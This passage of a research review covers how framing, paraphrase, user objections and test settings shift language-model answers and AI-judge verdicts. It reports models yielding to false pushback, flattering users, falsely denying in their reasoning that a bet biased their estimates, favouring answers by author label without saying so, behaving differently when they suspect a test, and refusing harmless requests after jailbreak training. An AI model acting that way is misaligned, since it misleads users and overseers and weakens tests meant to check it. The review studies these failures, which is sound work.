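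University of Arizona News' *Study* (2026) describes another study of long conversations, by researchers at the university. They tested whether repeated false statements led a model to affirm misinformation, whether increasingly argumentative prompts could persuade it, and whether it corrected its errors. The seven models they tested, all now old, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3-70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

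GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm repeated misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven models did worse on obscure topics. This fits the pattern in the paraphrase studies, where wording mattered most on questions that a model could only just answer. DeepSeek-R1 appeared easiest to persuade, but mostly because it gave sarcastic replies that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably, so its ranking is weak evidence of how easily it is persuaded.

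Some models accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again within one conversation. The Arizona team calls this reverberation. When it happens, the user's final impression depends on when they stop asking.

Some newer models don't give way easily. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, asked 14 models questions on subjects such as health, law and history, then challenged each answer once. The challenges ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false", and some questioned the model's evidence or its right to give advice. Models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 did so in 40%.

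Models conceded in tone much more often than in content. They validated the user in 85% of replies, for example with praise or an apology, and when they apologised outright, they kept their original claim 59% of the time. This may be politeness, but a hurried reader could take "I apologise for the confusion" as a retraction.

When their advice was challenged, models also often deferred to an outside expert or source. They did this in 57% of replies about health advice and 49% about legal advice, compared with 6% for factual questions. Telling the user to ask a doctor is often right, but if the model had good reasons for its original advice, the user doesn't learn whether those reasons still hold after the objection.

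The researchers didn't score the original claims as right or wrong, so a dropped claim could be a mistake or a correction. The four categories are also approximate. Two human annotators agreed on what had happened to the claim in only 69% of the replies they both labelled. Much of their disagreement was about degree, such as whether a model had kept its claim or softened it.

A user's doubt doesn't always weaken a model's answer. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether models retreat from the scientific consensus when users signal scepticism and found the opposite. But some models were robust only by accident, and their robustness did not carry over to later turns or other subjects. A test with one sceptical message could therefore make a model look safer than it is in a long argument.

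### Yielding and updating

An assessor that hears appeals needs to be able to change its verdict. But it is hard to tell whether a model changed its answer because of a reason in the objection or simply because someone objected. A large number of changed answers can show the difference, if we know which of the original answers were right.

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, set out the arithmetic for yes-or-no questions. Let a be the share of a model's first answers that are correct, h the share of correct answers it changes after a challenge, and b the share of wrong answers it changes. In the terms used here, h is the corrupting flip rate and b the corrective flip rate. Then

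change in accuracy = (1 − a)b − ah

This is positive only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). For the challenges to raise its accuracy, a model that starts at 90% must therefore be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. The required ratio rises with the model's initial accuracy, because a more accurate model has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to lose.

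In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini first answered 91.8% of questions correctly. An assistant described as an expert then argued briefly for the opposite answer. The model changed 70.0% of its wrong answers and 27.7% of its correct ones. The difference between these rates shows that it was using the evidence to some extent. But out of 1,000 questions, it would gain about 57 correct answers and lose about 254, lowering its accuracy by 19.7 points.

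The main test used 1,989 questions from medicine, science and law, each with a passage of evidence meant to settle it. The other assistant gave a contrary answer without any argument. All five models in this test lost between 1.9 and 16.1 points of accuracy after an "expert" disagreed. Tang and Lin also tried four newer models on 250 questions. GPT-5.6-terra lost 8.8 points, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever changed its answer and lost no accuracy.

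Comparing the expert with an anonymous assistant who made the same objection isolates the effect of the word "expert". GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9% of its correct answers when the expert objected and 10.0% when the assistant did. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its answers slightly less often for the expert than for the assistant. In a stricter comparison, both sources gave the same two-sentence argument. The "expert" label then made three older models change their answers 4 to 6 percentage points more often, and the four newer models 2 points more often on average.

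Giving more weight to an expert can be reasonable. Models also responded sensibly to information about reliability. When the prompt added that the expert "may be wrong", Claude Sonnet 4 changed 1.4% of its answers, compared with 7.8% without those words.

These experiments may exaggerate the harm. The other assistant always disagreed, whether the model was right or wrong, so its disagreement gave no clue to whether an answer was correct. Real experts disagree more often with wrong answers. Suppose an expert objected to 80% of GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers and only 5% of its right ones, and the model responded to each objection at the rates above. Out of 1,000 questions, it would gain about 46 correct answers and lose about 13. Its accuracy would rise by about 3 points, although the same readiness to give way lowered it by 20 points when the other assistant always disagreed.

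Whether a model yields too easily therefore depends partly on who will be challenging it. A doctor who has examined the patient is likely to have a good reason for objecting, but a student who wants a higher mark has a motive to dispute anything below the maximum, even if the mark is correct. The student's case is much closer to the conditions of the experiment. The same problem arises when people challenge an AI judge's verdicts.

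This also affects how we read an encouraging result from Arizona, where four of the seven models corrected all their errors when given a second opportunity (a corrective flip rate of 100%). A second opportunity would still lower the overall accuracy of a model that starts at 90% if it also made the model abandon more than about 11% of its correct answers (0.1/0.9).

### Signs of a test

The last kind of framing is the setting. A task may look like an exam because it has lettered options, an invented company or an implausibly neat moral dilemma. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested, or behaves as if it did. The term doesn't imply consciousness. Training text contains many benchmarks and descriptions of AI safety tests, so a model can learn what they look like.

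This matters because a test is useful only if it predicts what happens elsewhere. Suppose a model cuts corners on 10% of the tasks it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of test tasks as tests, the testers will observe a rate of 2.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%). Users whose tasks the model almost always takes to be real will see a rate close to 10%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the testers more confident in the 2.8% figure without bringing it closer to the rate those users see.

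The effect is probably small for plain factual questions, where a model would give the same answer either way. It is a bigger concern for tests of conduct, such as whether a model will deceive someone or exceed its permissions, because training may have taught the model how to behave in situations that resemble them. The pressure experiments fall in between. A user who moves from mild disagreement to claimed expertise to invented evidence follows a recognisable script, and a model might hold firmer, or give way more easily, than it would with a real, confused person.

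Companies discuss the problem in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests. But the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo was right not to treat the apparently good results as reassurance.

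Such remarks are an imperfect measure. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention the possibility without acting on it. The scenarios that prompt the remark may also be the strangest ones, in which the model would have behaved differently anyway. Researchers can get closer to the cause by comparing the model's behaviour on two versions of the same task, one more realistic than the other. If they have access to the model's workings, they can also try to weaken its internal signal that it is in a test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests.

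Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. Claude Mythos 5, for instance, often decided that the real people in the AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident were simulated. A model that believes nothing is at stake may take risks it would otherwise avoid, so a test that looks artificial can overstate a danger as well as hide it. Newer Claude models behaved better in recreations of that incident, but those results alone couldn't show whether they would also behave better outside a test.

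## Why framing matters to a model, and what reduces the effect

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model's answer depends on framing, and these reasons call for different remedies. Asking a question in five wordings may help if the model's errors vary from one wording to another, but not if it tends towards the same wrong answer in all of them.

### Five candidate causes

A language model learns by predicting text, so it may do better with wordings and answers that are common in its training text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Embers of Autoregression*. When they had GPT-4 decode messages in a simple cipher, it succeeded 51% of the time if the decoded message was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely string of words. The decoding rule was the same, so a program that simply applied it would have done equally well on both.

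If this were the main cause, models would be more accurate on more common wordings. GPT-4's trouble with base 9 fits this prediction, as does the finding that swapping in synonyms lowered accuracy more than rearranging sentences. But it is a much weaker explanation for why a model changes its answer when a user states an opinion.

A second possibility is that the model has stored a fact but only some wordings retrieve it. Faghih and colleagues suggest this as one reason models answer many more questions correctly under at least one wording than under all of them. They argue that a correct answer to an open question is rarely luck, because a model asked for the capital of France could name any of thousands of cities. That holds for a model that knows nothing about France, but a model that is equally likely to answer Sydney or Canberra when asked for the capital of Australia will be right under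 about half of the wordings, and this doesn't seem enough to count as knowledge.

A third possible cause is training on human approval. People tend to rate a reply more highly when it agrees with them, so this training can reward agreement. Pres and colleagues cite a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 after users grew frustrated with its flattery. If this is the cause, errors should lean towards whatever the user seems to believe. That could explain the experiments in which models changed their answers when someone objected without giving a reason, but it can't explain why deleting two colons changes a score.

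Sometimes a question is ambiguous, and the model interprets it differently each time. More precise wording should then make the answers more consistent. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) found that, across 132,000 prompt variants, the prompts that performed best also had the least variable results, and they tended to use technical terms and state explicitly what to do. A tool that rewrote prompts in this style reduced variance by up to 40.7% on programming tasks. Part of the link between performance and consistency may be arithmetic, because results that are nearly always right have little room to vary. For pass-or-fail results, the variance is 0.25 at a 50% success rate and 0.09 at 90%. Ambiguity also can't explain all the changed answers to school arithmetic problems, because some answers still changed when two models had to agree that the paraphrases were equivalent.

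The last possible explanation is chance. If chance alone were responsible, answers would change as often when the wording stayed the same as when it changed. By that test, chance explained only a small part of the changes in Zhang and colleagues' study of advice, but most of the disagreement in Yun and colleagues' medical study.

These causes can act together. If a model gives two answers almost equal probability, a rare word, a hint from the user or a rounding error could each determine which one it outputs. That would explain why so many studies find the largest effects on questions that a model can barely answer.

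### Evidence from inside the models

Most research on paraphrases compares only the text models write, as *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) points out. A few recent studies have looked at the calculations that produce the text. A model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it would give if it stopped at a particular layer.

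*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) used this method on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, in a counting task where the correct answer was 10. Under two of five wordings, the estimate just before a late layer was 10, but the model answered 10 under one and 14 under the other. In the second case, the model seems to have had the right count but not used it in its answer, which supports the idea that knowledge can be present without reaching the output. But under a third wording, the estimate was 8 and the model still answered 10, and the researchers found no single mechanism that explained all five results.

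In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. The model avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time. This rose to 86% when they replaced its internal activations (the numbers passed between layers) at every layer with those recorded for the same question without the hint. That improvement is unsurprising, because replacing the activations at every layer comes close to giving the model the original question. Replacing them at one middle layer was a more informative test, and it raised the figure only to 65%. The hint must also have influenced the answer by other routes, so engineers are unlikely to be able to remove the effect by repairing one part of the model.

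Examples of such changes can be hard to find. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), only 0.16% of paraphrase pairs in a standard test changed the answers of MedGemma-4B, a model that reads medical images. The researchers therefore collected 158 pairs of questions about chest X-rays in which the answer did change. They relied partly on a similarity score to check that the paired questions had the same meaning, but such a score can miss a reversed meaning. Some of the 158 pairs may therefore be different questions that should have different answers.

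### When a model's own values shape the answer

A sixth cause is that the model itself favours one outcome. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities that are hard to check, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user asked for the most accurate estimate but mentioned a bet with a friend. In one version, a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. The other version swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's median answer to the same question without the bet.

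The bet has no effect on how many spots giraffes have, so a model that ignored it would land on the "good" side half the time. The researchers define bias as

bias = 2(p − 0.5)

where p is the share of estimates on the good side. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, which means that about 90% of their estimates triggered the good donation. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias among the leading models, at 0.16, or 58% of estimates.

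In one run, the donation would go to the good cause if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. During its reasoning, the estimate fell from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while the model repeatedly wrote that the estimate was honest and not influenced by the bet. Qwen3.6 was also biased, but it often wrote in its reasoning that it should aim for the good cause.

The bias was at or near its highest when the only thing at stake was whether the user and the friend had to run 200 metres naked, so it isn't only about charity. A wish to please the user doesn't fully explain it either, since the user had asked for accuracy. But that wish may still play some part, because Claude models also leaned towards letting the user choose the charity when the estimate decided only who would choose.

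Other tests were closer to everyday use. When a user was thinking of investing in an AI company and asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude. GPT models showed no such preference, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. In another test, a user with an interesting job was offered a duller, better-paid one and asked for research on whether interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape dull jobs more often when the offer came from Anthropic (50% of replies) than when the user would be leaving Anthropic (15%). Each reply could look reasonable by itself, because the paper is real and relevant.

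Betley and colleagues warn against using these results to rank models. They developed most of the tests on Claude models, and a model may show no bias because it has no preference between the outcomes. Models' preferences for their own companies were small. The instructions Anthropic gives Claude in its own app often greatly reduced bias on the giraffe-style questions.

### What a stated explanation can reveal

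Reading a model's reasoning seems an easy way to find out whether framing affected its answer. The difficulty is that the bias shows up only as a difference between groups of answers, so nobody can tell whether a particular answer was biased. Betley and colleagues estimate the biased share of answers as

(p with the bet − p without it) / (1 − p without it)

Suppose 90 of 100 answers favour the good side with the bet, compared with 50 without it. The formula gives 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, so about 80 answers were biased. If the reasoning denied any bias in 60 of the 90 favourable answers, the other 30 could account for at most 30 of the biased answers. At least 50 biased answers must then have come with a false denial. This is a minimum because it assumes that all 30 favourable answers without a denial were biased. In Claude models, even the minimum was a large share of the bias.

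For most commercial models, the researchers could read only a summary of the reasoning. When they examined the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, they found that it almost never acknowledged the bet's influence, and that the summaries had made the model look more candid than it was.

A model that falsely denies being biased isn't necessarily lying. It may be trying to be accurate but unable to detect its own bias, or training may have penalised admissions. The first explanation is harder to accept in another test, where models had to choose at random between two leisure activities. GPT-5.5's choices correlated strongly with its stated preferences (0.82). When it could use a clock as a source of random numbers, the correlation was still 0.53, because it often read the time before deciding which digits would mean which activity. With a simulated coin, the correlation fell to 0.14.

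An admission in the reasoning is therefore useful evidence that framing mattered, but a denial or silence is very weak evidence that it didn't. A better test is to change the suspected detail and compare many answers, as the researchers did when they swapped the causes.

Removing the detail can be safer still. Betley and colleagues had two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, choose the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to different models. Both agents favoured answers labelled with the names of more capable models, and never mentioned this in the text they wrote for the user. Telling them to load only the data appropriate for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both.

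### Asking in several wordings

The most obvious remedy is to ask the question in several ways and take the most common answer. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues tested this in *When Punctuation Matters* (2025), using GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten tasks and changing only the format of the prompt. The average gap between the best and worst format fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 points for each model. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of formats, because the model has to answer every one.

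Voting also did little for accuracy in the paraphrase experiments of Faghih and colleagues. It raised the score above that for the original wording in only 8 of 52 combinations of model and benchmark. This comparison understates the benefit of voting a little, because users don't word their questions like benchmark questions. On the school arithmetic problems, GPT-4.1 scored about four points higher with a vote than on an average paraphrase, almost matching its score on the original wording. Voting could therefore add a few points for someone who words a question carelessly.

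Faghih and colleagues also tested a method that takes less compute, called self-paraphrasing. The model writes several paraphrases of the question, then gives one answer with all of them in its context. On a sample of SimpleQA's factual questions, the share of correct answers rose for six of seven models. The table shows four of the seven.

| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Not attempted, before → after |
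|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |

GPT-4.1's correct answers rose by 2.4 points with hardly any more errors. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose by 3.1 points and its wrong answers by 28.7, mainly because it said "I don't know" less often. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from about 19% to 15%. For most of the models, the result looks more like increased guessing, although the researchers present it as evidence that self-paraphrasing recovers hidden knowledge. In a medical adviser, the added errors would outweigh the added correct answers.

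### Templates, calibration and longer reasoning

A company can also put every question into one fixed template. This is easy to do and removes variation in layout, but not in the words that users type. It also doesn't make the answers right. If the template favours "no", every user's answers will be biased the same way, and nobody will notice any inconsistency. Since Sclar and colleagues found that a good format for one model is often a poor one for another, the company would have to test the template again whenever it changed models.

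Seleznyov and colleagues compared several more elaborate methods on eight open models with up to nine billion parameters. They used 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, each in ten formats. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two worked examples.

| Method | How it works | Models with a significantly smaller gap between formats | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Subtracts the model's average leaning towards each option | 6 of 8 | Rose for all 8 |
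| Averaging over formats | Averages each option's probability across several formats | 4 of 8 | Fell |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Trains the model further on examples in many formats | 1 of 8 | Rose most |

Averaging lowered accuracy because a single bad format could distort the result. A majority vote largely avoids this problem. Fine-tuning needs suitable training examples, and when the examples came from a different kind of task, accuracy fell below the baseline.

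Batch calibration was the best all-round method and costs almost nothing to run. For each possible answer y to a question x, it computes

score(y) = log p(y | x) − the average of log p(y | x′) over all questions x′ in the batch

and picks the answer with the highest score. A model that leans towards "no" on every question loses that advantage. The method depends on the right answers being fairly evenly spread. If 90 of 100 X-rays really are clear, it treats part of the model's justified leaning towards "clear" as a bias and pushes borderline cases towards disease. When the researchers made one answer correct 90% of the time, calibration fell behind the ordinary prompt. Screening programmes, where most people are healthy, are exactly this kind of case.

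They also found that models' results varied much less across formats when software ranked the permitted answers by probability than when the model wrote its answer out. With Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 1.5 points with ranking and 16 with written answers. Hua and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, probably because they marked written answers by meaning, whereas Seleznyov and colleagues required an exact match with the answer key. A company could easily pay to fix a sensitivity to format that better marking would have removed.

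Longer reasoning helps on some tasks, as the paraphrase and negation experiments showed, but it takes more time and computing. In the giraffe-style questions, most models' longer runs were less biased, partly because models tended to stop early when their first estimate was favorable and continue when it wasn't. Longer reasoning may also reduce bias itself, since three Claude Opus models were less biased at their maximum reasoning setting than at a high one.

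### Training for consistency

Developers usually train a model by scoring one answer at a time. Pres and colleagues argue that this can't reliably catch failures that appear only when we compare answers. For example, a reply that agrees with the user may be sensible on its own, and the problem is visible only if another user with the opposite opinion gets the opposite reply. Value leakage also shows up only when we compare answers.

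Their proposal is to score groups of related answers as well. In one version, training maximises

L + λ × E[φ]

where L is the usual score for individual answers, E[φ] is the average of a consistency score φ over related questions, and λ sets how much consistency counts. For example, φ could be 0 when two answers agree and −1 when they conflict.

Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already tried a form of consistency training. They first asked a model a plain question and saved its answer. They then added a misleading hint, such as a user's preference for a wrong option, and trained the model to give the saved answer anyway. The method needs no answer key, and because the model trains on its own answers, it doesn't pick up an older model's habits. When they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from GPT-3.5 instead, its accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell from 90.3% to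 66.4%.

After training on its own answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided the user's wrong suggestion 89.2% of the time, up from 86.0%, but its MMLU score fell by 1.2 points. The open model Gemma 3 27B improved more, from 67.8% to 79.5%, with no loss on MMLU. A second version of the training, which matched the model's internal activations instead of its words, worked about as well.

The researchers also used the method against jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. On one test, the success rate of such attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on a test of harmless requests that look harmful, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%, so the model had become consistent partly by refusing too much. The training against hints could have a similar problem. Its test used only wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show whether the model would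 still accept correct ones.

Training models to be less sensitive to wording in general has been less successful. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four models with up to eight billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with unfamiliar tasks. They compared training on many prompt templates with two methods that explicitly reward consistency. Training on many templates usually did as well or better, especially when each training step used only one template. For the smallest Llama model, it raised the score under the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the expected answer. Even so, the gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40–57% across the methods.

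The consistency methods changed what they were designed to change during training, but the benefit mostly disappeared on new tasks. Sadrieh and Štefánik also found that different templates pulled 57–64% of the model's parameters in opposite directions, so training steps that mixed templates partly cancelled out. Larger models may behave differently.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because Irpan and colleagues trained against one known kind of hint and tested on the same kind, while Sadrieh and Štefánik wanted robustness to carry over to new tasks and templates. Consistency training therefore looks most promising for a specific, known weakness. Even then it needs checking, because the saved answer may be wrong. Pres and colleagues cite an experiment in which consistency training made sycophancy worse.

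### What a vote can't fix

Suppose a model answers one yes-or-no question correctly in 60% of all reasonable wordings and another correctly in 40%. We choose n wordings at random, where n is odd, and take the majority answer. If p is the share of wordings that give the right answer, the chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

| Wordings in the vote | Right on the 60% question | Right on the 40% question | Average accuracy | Chance that two separate votes agree |
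|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 50% | 57% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 50% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 50% | 96% |

The vote is nearly always right on the first question and wrong on the second. Average accuracy doesn't change, but the system becomes far more consistent, so anyone who tested only its consistency would think it had greatly improved. This may largely explain why GPT-4.1's gap between formats nearly halved while its accuracy stayed the same. Training a model to give its own majority answer would have the same effect, but the model would then have learned the mistake on the second question.

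Voting works better when there are many possible wrong answers. If 40% of wordings give the right number and the rest are divided equally among three wrong ones, the right number will win a large enough vote. Arithmetic mistakes are often scattered like this. Verdicts such as "guilty or not guilty" and "pass or fail" have only one wrong answer, so every error counts as a vote for it.

Taking the median across several wordings makes the result worse when every wording contains the source of the error. If 90% of a model's estimates fall on the side that sends money to a good cause, the median of five will do so 99% of the time. Rewording the question helps only if it also changes the bet. Adding other models, as some panels of AI judges do, helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

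The size of the majority is still useful information. A 60–40 split shows that the answer depends on wording, but it doesn't show which side is right, because the two questions in the table would produce equally close votes. An assessor that reports the split, rather than only the winner, can refer close cases to a person. A unanimous vote gives no such warning, even when every wording shares the same error. Finding that kind of error requires either testing cases with known answers or deliberately changing the detail that might be causing it.

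## AI systems as judges of other work

An AI judge receives a prompt containing the work and an instruction on what to decide. Many prompts also include a rubric, which explains what each verdict means, and some include a correct answer for comparison. The judge may label a single piece of work ("safe" or "unsafe") or score it, often from 1 to 5. In a pairwise task, it picks the better of two pieces. Software then extracts the verdict from the reply. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, includes a five-point safety rubric in which 1 means a response contains nothing harmful, 3 means reasonable reviewers could disagree, and 5 means the response is extremely harmful.

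Companies use AI judges to score benchmarks, classify online content and provide feedback for training new models. A biased judge does the most lasting damage in training, because the new model learns to produce whatever the judge rewards.

### Order, length and self-preference

In a pairwise task, the judge may favour whichever answer comes first (or second). The usual test is to show every pair twice, with the order swapped. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) evaluated 21 judges from nine developers and ran this test on 17 of them. Swapping the order changed an average of 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench, where the judge predicts which chatbot answer people preferred, and 17.3% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini changed 12.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 38.0% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each changed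 only about 2% on JudgeBench.

When swapping the order of two answers changes an AI judge's verdict, the change is sometimes due to chance, since most judges' verdicts also vary a little when the order stays the same. A common remedy is to ask for a verdict in both orders and record a tie if the two conflict. This doubles the number of judgments needed and removes any consistent advantage for one position.

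Norman and colleagues found almost no bias towards longer answers, with a correlation below 0.011 between length difference and verdict for every judge. This is hard to reconcile with Bellibatlu and colleagues' finding that people chose the longer response in about 70% of usable comparisons from the same benchmark, MT-Bench. A judge that agrees with people more than 80% of the time should also choose longer responses more often than not, if only because they tend to be better. The near-zero correlation may therefore come from how the researchers calculated it. A fairer test of length bias is to pad or shorten an answer without changing its content and see whether the score changes.

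Self-preference means that a judge favours its own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models recognise and favour their own writing, but Norman and colleagues cite this result without testing it. Self-preference is difficult to measure because the essays a model wrote may actually be better. Researchers need human verdicts on the same pairs of essays to tell whether the model's preference is a bias. Betley and colleagues found that coding agents favour answers labelled as coming from capable models. Hiding the authors' names helps with that bias, but a judge might still recognise its own style.

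### Rewording the instruction

The instruction given to a judge can also affect its verdict. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 judges whether a text had some property and, separately, whether it lacked it. In one task, they asked whether a comment was toxic and then whether it was non-toxic. A consistent judge answers "yes" to exactly one of these questions. In other tasks, the judges checked facts, checked grammar and looked for responses that give usable help with something prohibited.

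All 14 judges gave contradictory answers on some items. The rate was 5.7% for GPT-5-mini, 5.8% for GPT-5 and 66% for the tiny Llama 3.2 1B, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5's rate was 2.1% for toxicity but 10.7% for prohibited help. Llama models slightly favoured "yes" answers, and OpenAI's models slightly favoured "no".

These rates include any contradictions that would occur if the judge were asked the same question twice. Even so, if 5% of verdicts on a million posts depended on whether a company asked "is this harmful?" or "is this safe?", the choice of question would decide what happened to 50,000 posts. The true number would probably be lower because most posts are easier to classify than test items.

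Reversing a question can also make a consistent judge look inconsistent, as it did in the withdrawn first version of JudgeSense. The reversed instruction asked whether a response contained factual errors, so the correct answer for an accurate response was "NO", while for the other instructions it was "YES". Bellibatlu and colleagues recognised the mistake partly because the apparent flip rate was nearly the same for every judge, whereas a real weakness would probably vary between models. Hwang and colleagues avoided this by counting opposite answers to a question and its reversal as consistent.

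The current version of JudgeSense has 25 judges and 880 items. The table shows how much less often judges agreed with themselves when the instruction changed than when it stayed the same. For each task, it leaves out judges that were too noisy to assess.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Average loss of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
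| Choose the response people preferred | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | 3.4 points |

Models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, so Bellibatlu and colleagues did not treat them as independent evidence. After this correction, they could be confident of a loss greater than two points only on the first two tasks.

Much of the effect on ratings comes from the five-point scale. Merging scores of 1–3 and 4–5 into two categories reduced the loss from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most of the original changes were by a single point, which matters little unless it separates a pass from a fail. The ratings were also poor to begin with. The best judge matched the human score on 45.2% of summaries, while a program that always answered "4" would have matched it on 34.8%.

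A judge's consistency can also depend on how software connects to it. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both directly and through an agent program that sent it items in batches of fifty. On the summaries, its agreement with itself under identical instructions was 99.8% when run directly and 68.4% through the agent program. A judge tested directly may therefore be much less consistent when run inside an agent.

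Another judge, a Claude Sonnet model, refused about a quarter of the requests about relevance, which used passages from Covid research. If software drops refusals without reporting them, the score covers only the items that the judge answered.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Subasic, Levert and colleagues tested five models as judges on 12 datasets, using five wordings of the instructions with each model. When a judge was given the same wording again, its agreement with itself was 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement across different wordings was much lower, though the paper gives both 0.24 and an average of 0.40. Ten human annotators given the varied instructions reached 0.80.

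Some of the wordings may not be equivalent. "Clear and easy to comprehend" is a higher standard than "understandable", since a legal contract can be understandable without being easy to comprehend. But the human annotators faced the same differences and still agreed far more often, so these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

No wording of the judge's prompt was clearly the best. On three datasets with human scores, the judge's correlation with those scores was at most 0.02 higher with the best wording than with the default. Rewording the prompt changed individual scores a lot but not the overall quality of the judging, much as with paraphrased exam questions.

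Rewording the prompt sometimes changed which of four models ranked first. On a reading-comprehension task, GPT-4o ranged from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth. On one set of everyday dialogues, the order never changed. The comparison used only 100 examples per task, so if the models were nearly tied, a few verdicts could have reordered them.

Subasic and colleagues recommend combining the five verdicts. The table shows correlations with human scores.

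| Dataset | Default wording | Average of five | Majority verdict, other items dropped | Majority verdict, otherwise average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The researchers favour the fourth column, but it leaves out items on which no verdict got a majority. Those are likely to be the hardest ones, and an exam board can't refuse to mark them. When every item counts, a plain average does best on two of the three datasets. It still clearly beats a single wording, although some of the gain may come from judging each item five times rather than from varying the wording.

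### When somebody disputes the verdict

*Jagged Judges* tests what happens when somebody argues with an AI judge. It covers nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model made seven kinds of judgement, each on both a two-way and a five-point scale, giving 14 tasks. The models had to spot harmful responses, toxic text and AI-written text, and assess whether political answers hedged or refused. On the five-point scale, a verdict counted as changed only if it moved by at least two points.

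In the mildest tests, which added no argument, the researchers repeated the prompt, added a random string of characters marked to be ignored, or swapped the order of two opposing arguments. Averaged over these tests, each judge changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts.

The researchers next challenged the judge with scripted objections, repeated for up to ten turns. In a simple version, they asked whether it was sure. In others, they gave a counterargument, attributed the argument to an expert with 15 years' experience, or falsely claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed. In a further test, they alternated between the scripts. Finally, they had another AI model read the judge's replies and write new arguments designed to change its judgment.

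| Objection | Two-way scale, after 1 turn | Two-way scale, after 10 turns | Five-point scale, after 1 turn | Five-point scale, after 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Claimed expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
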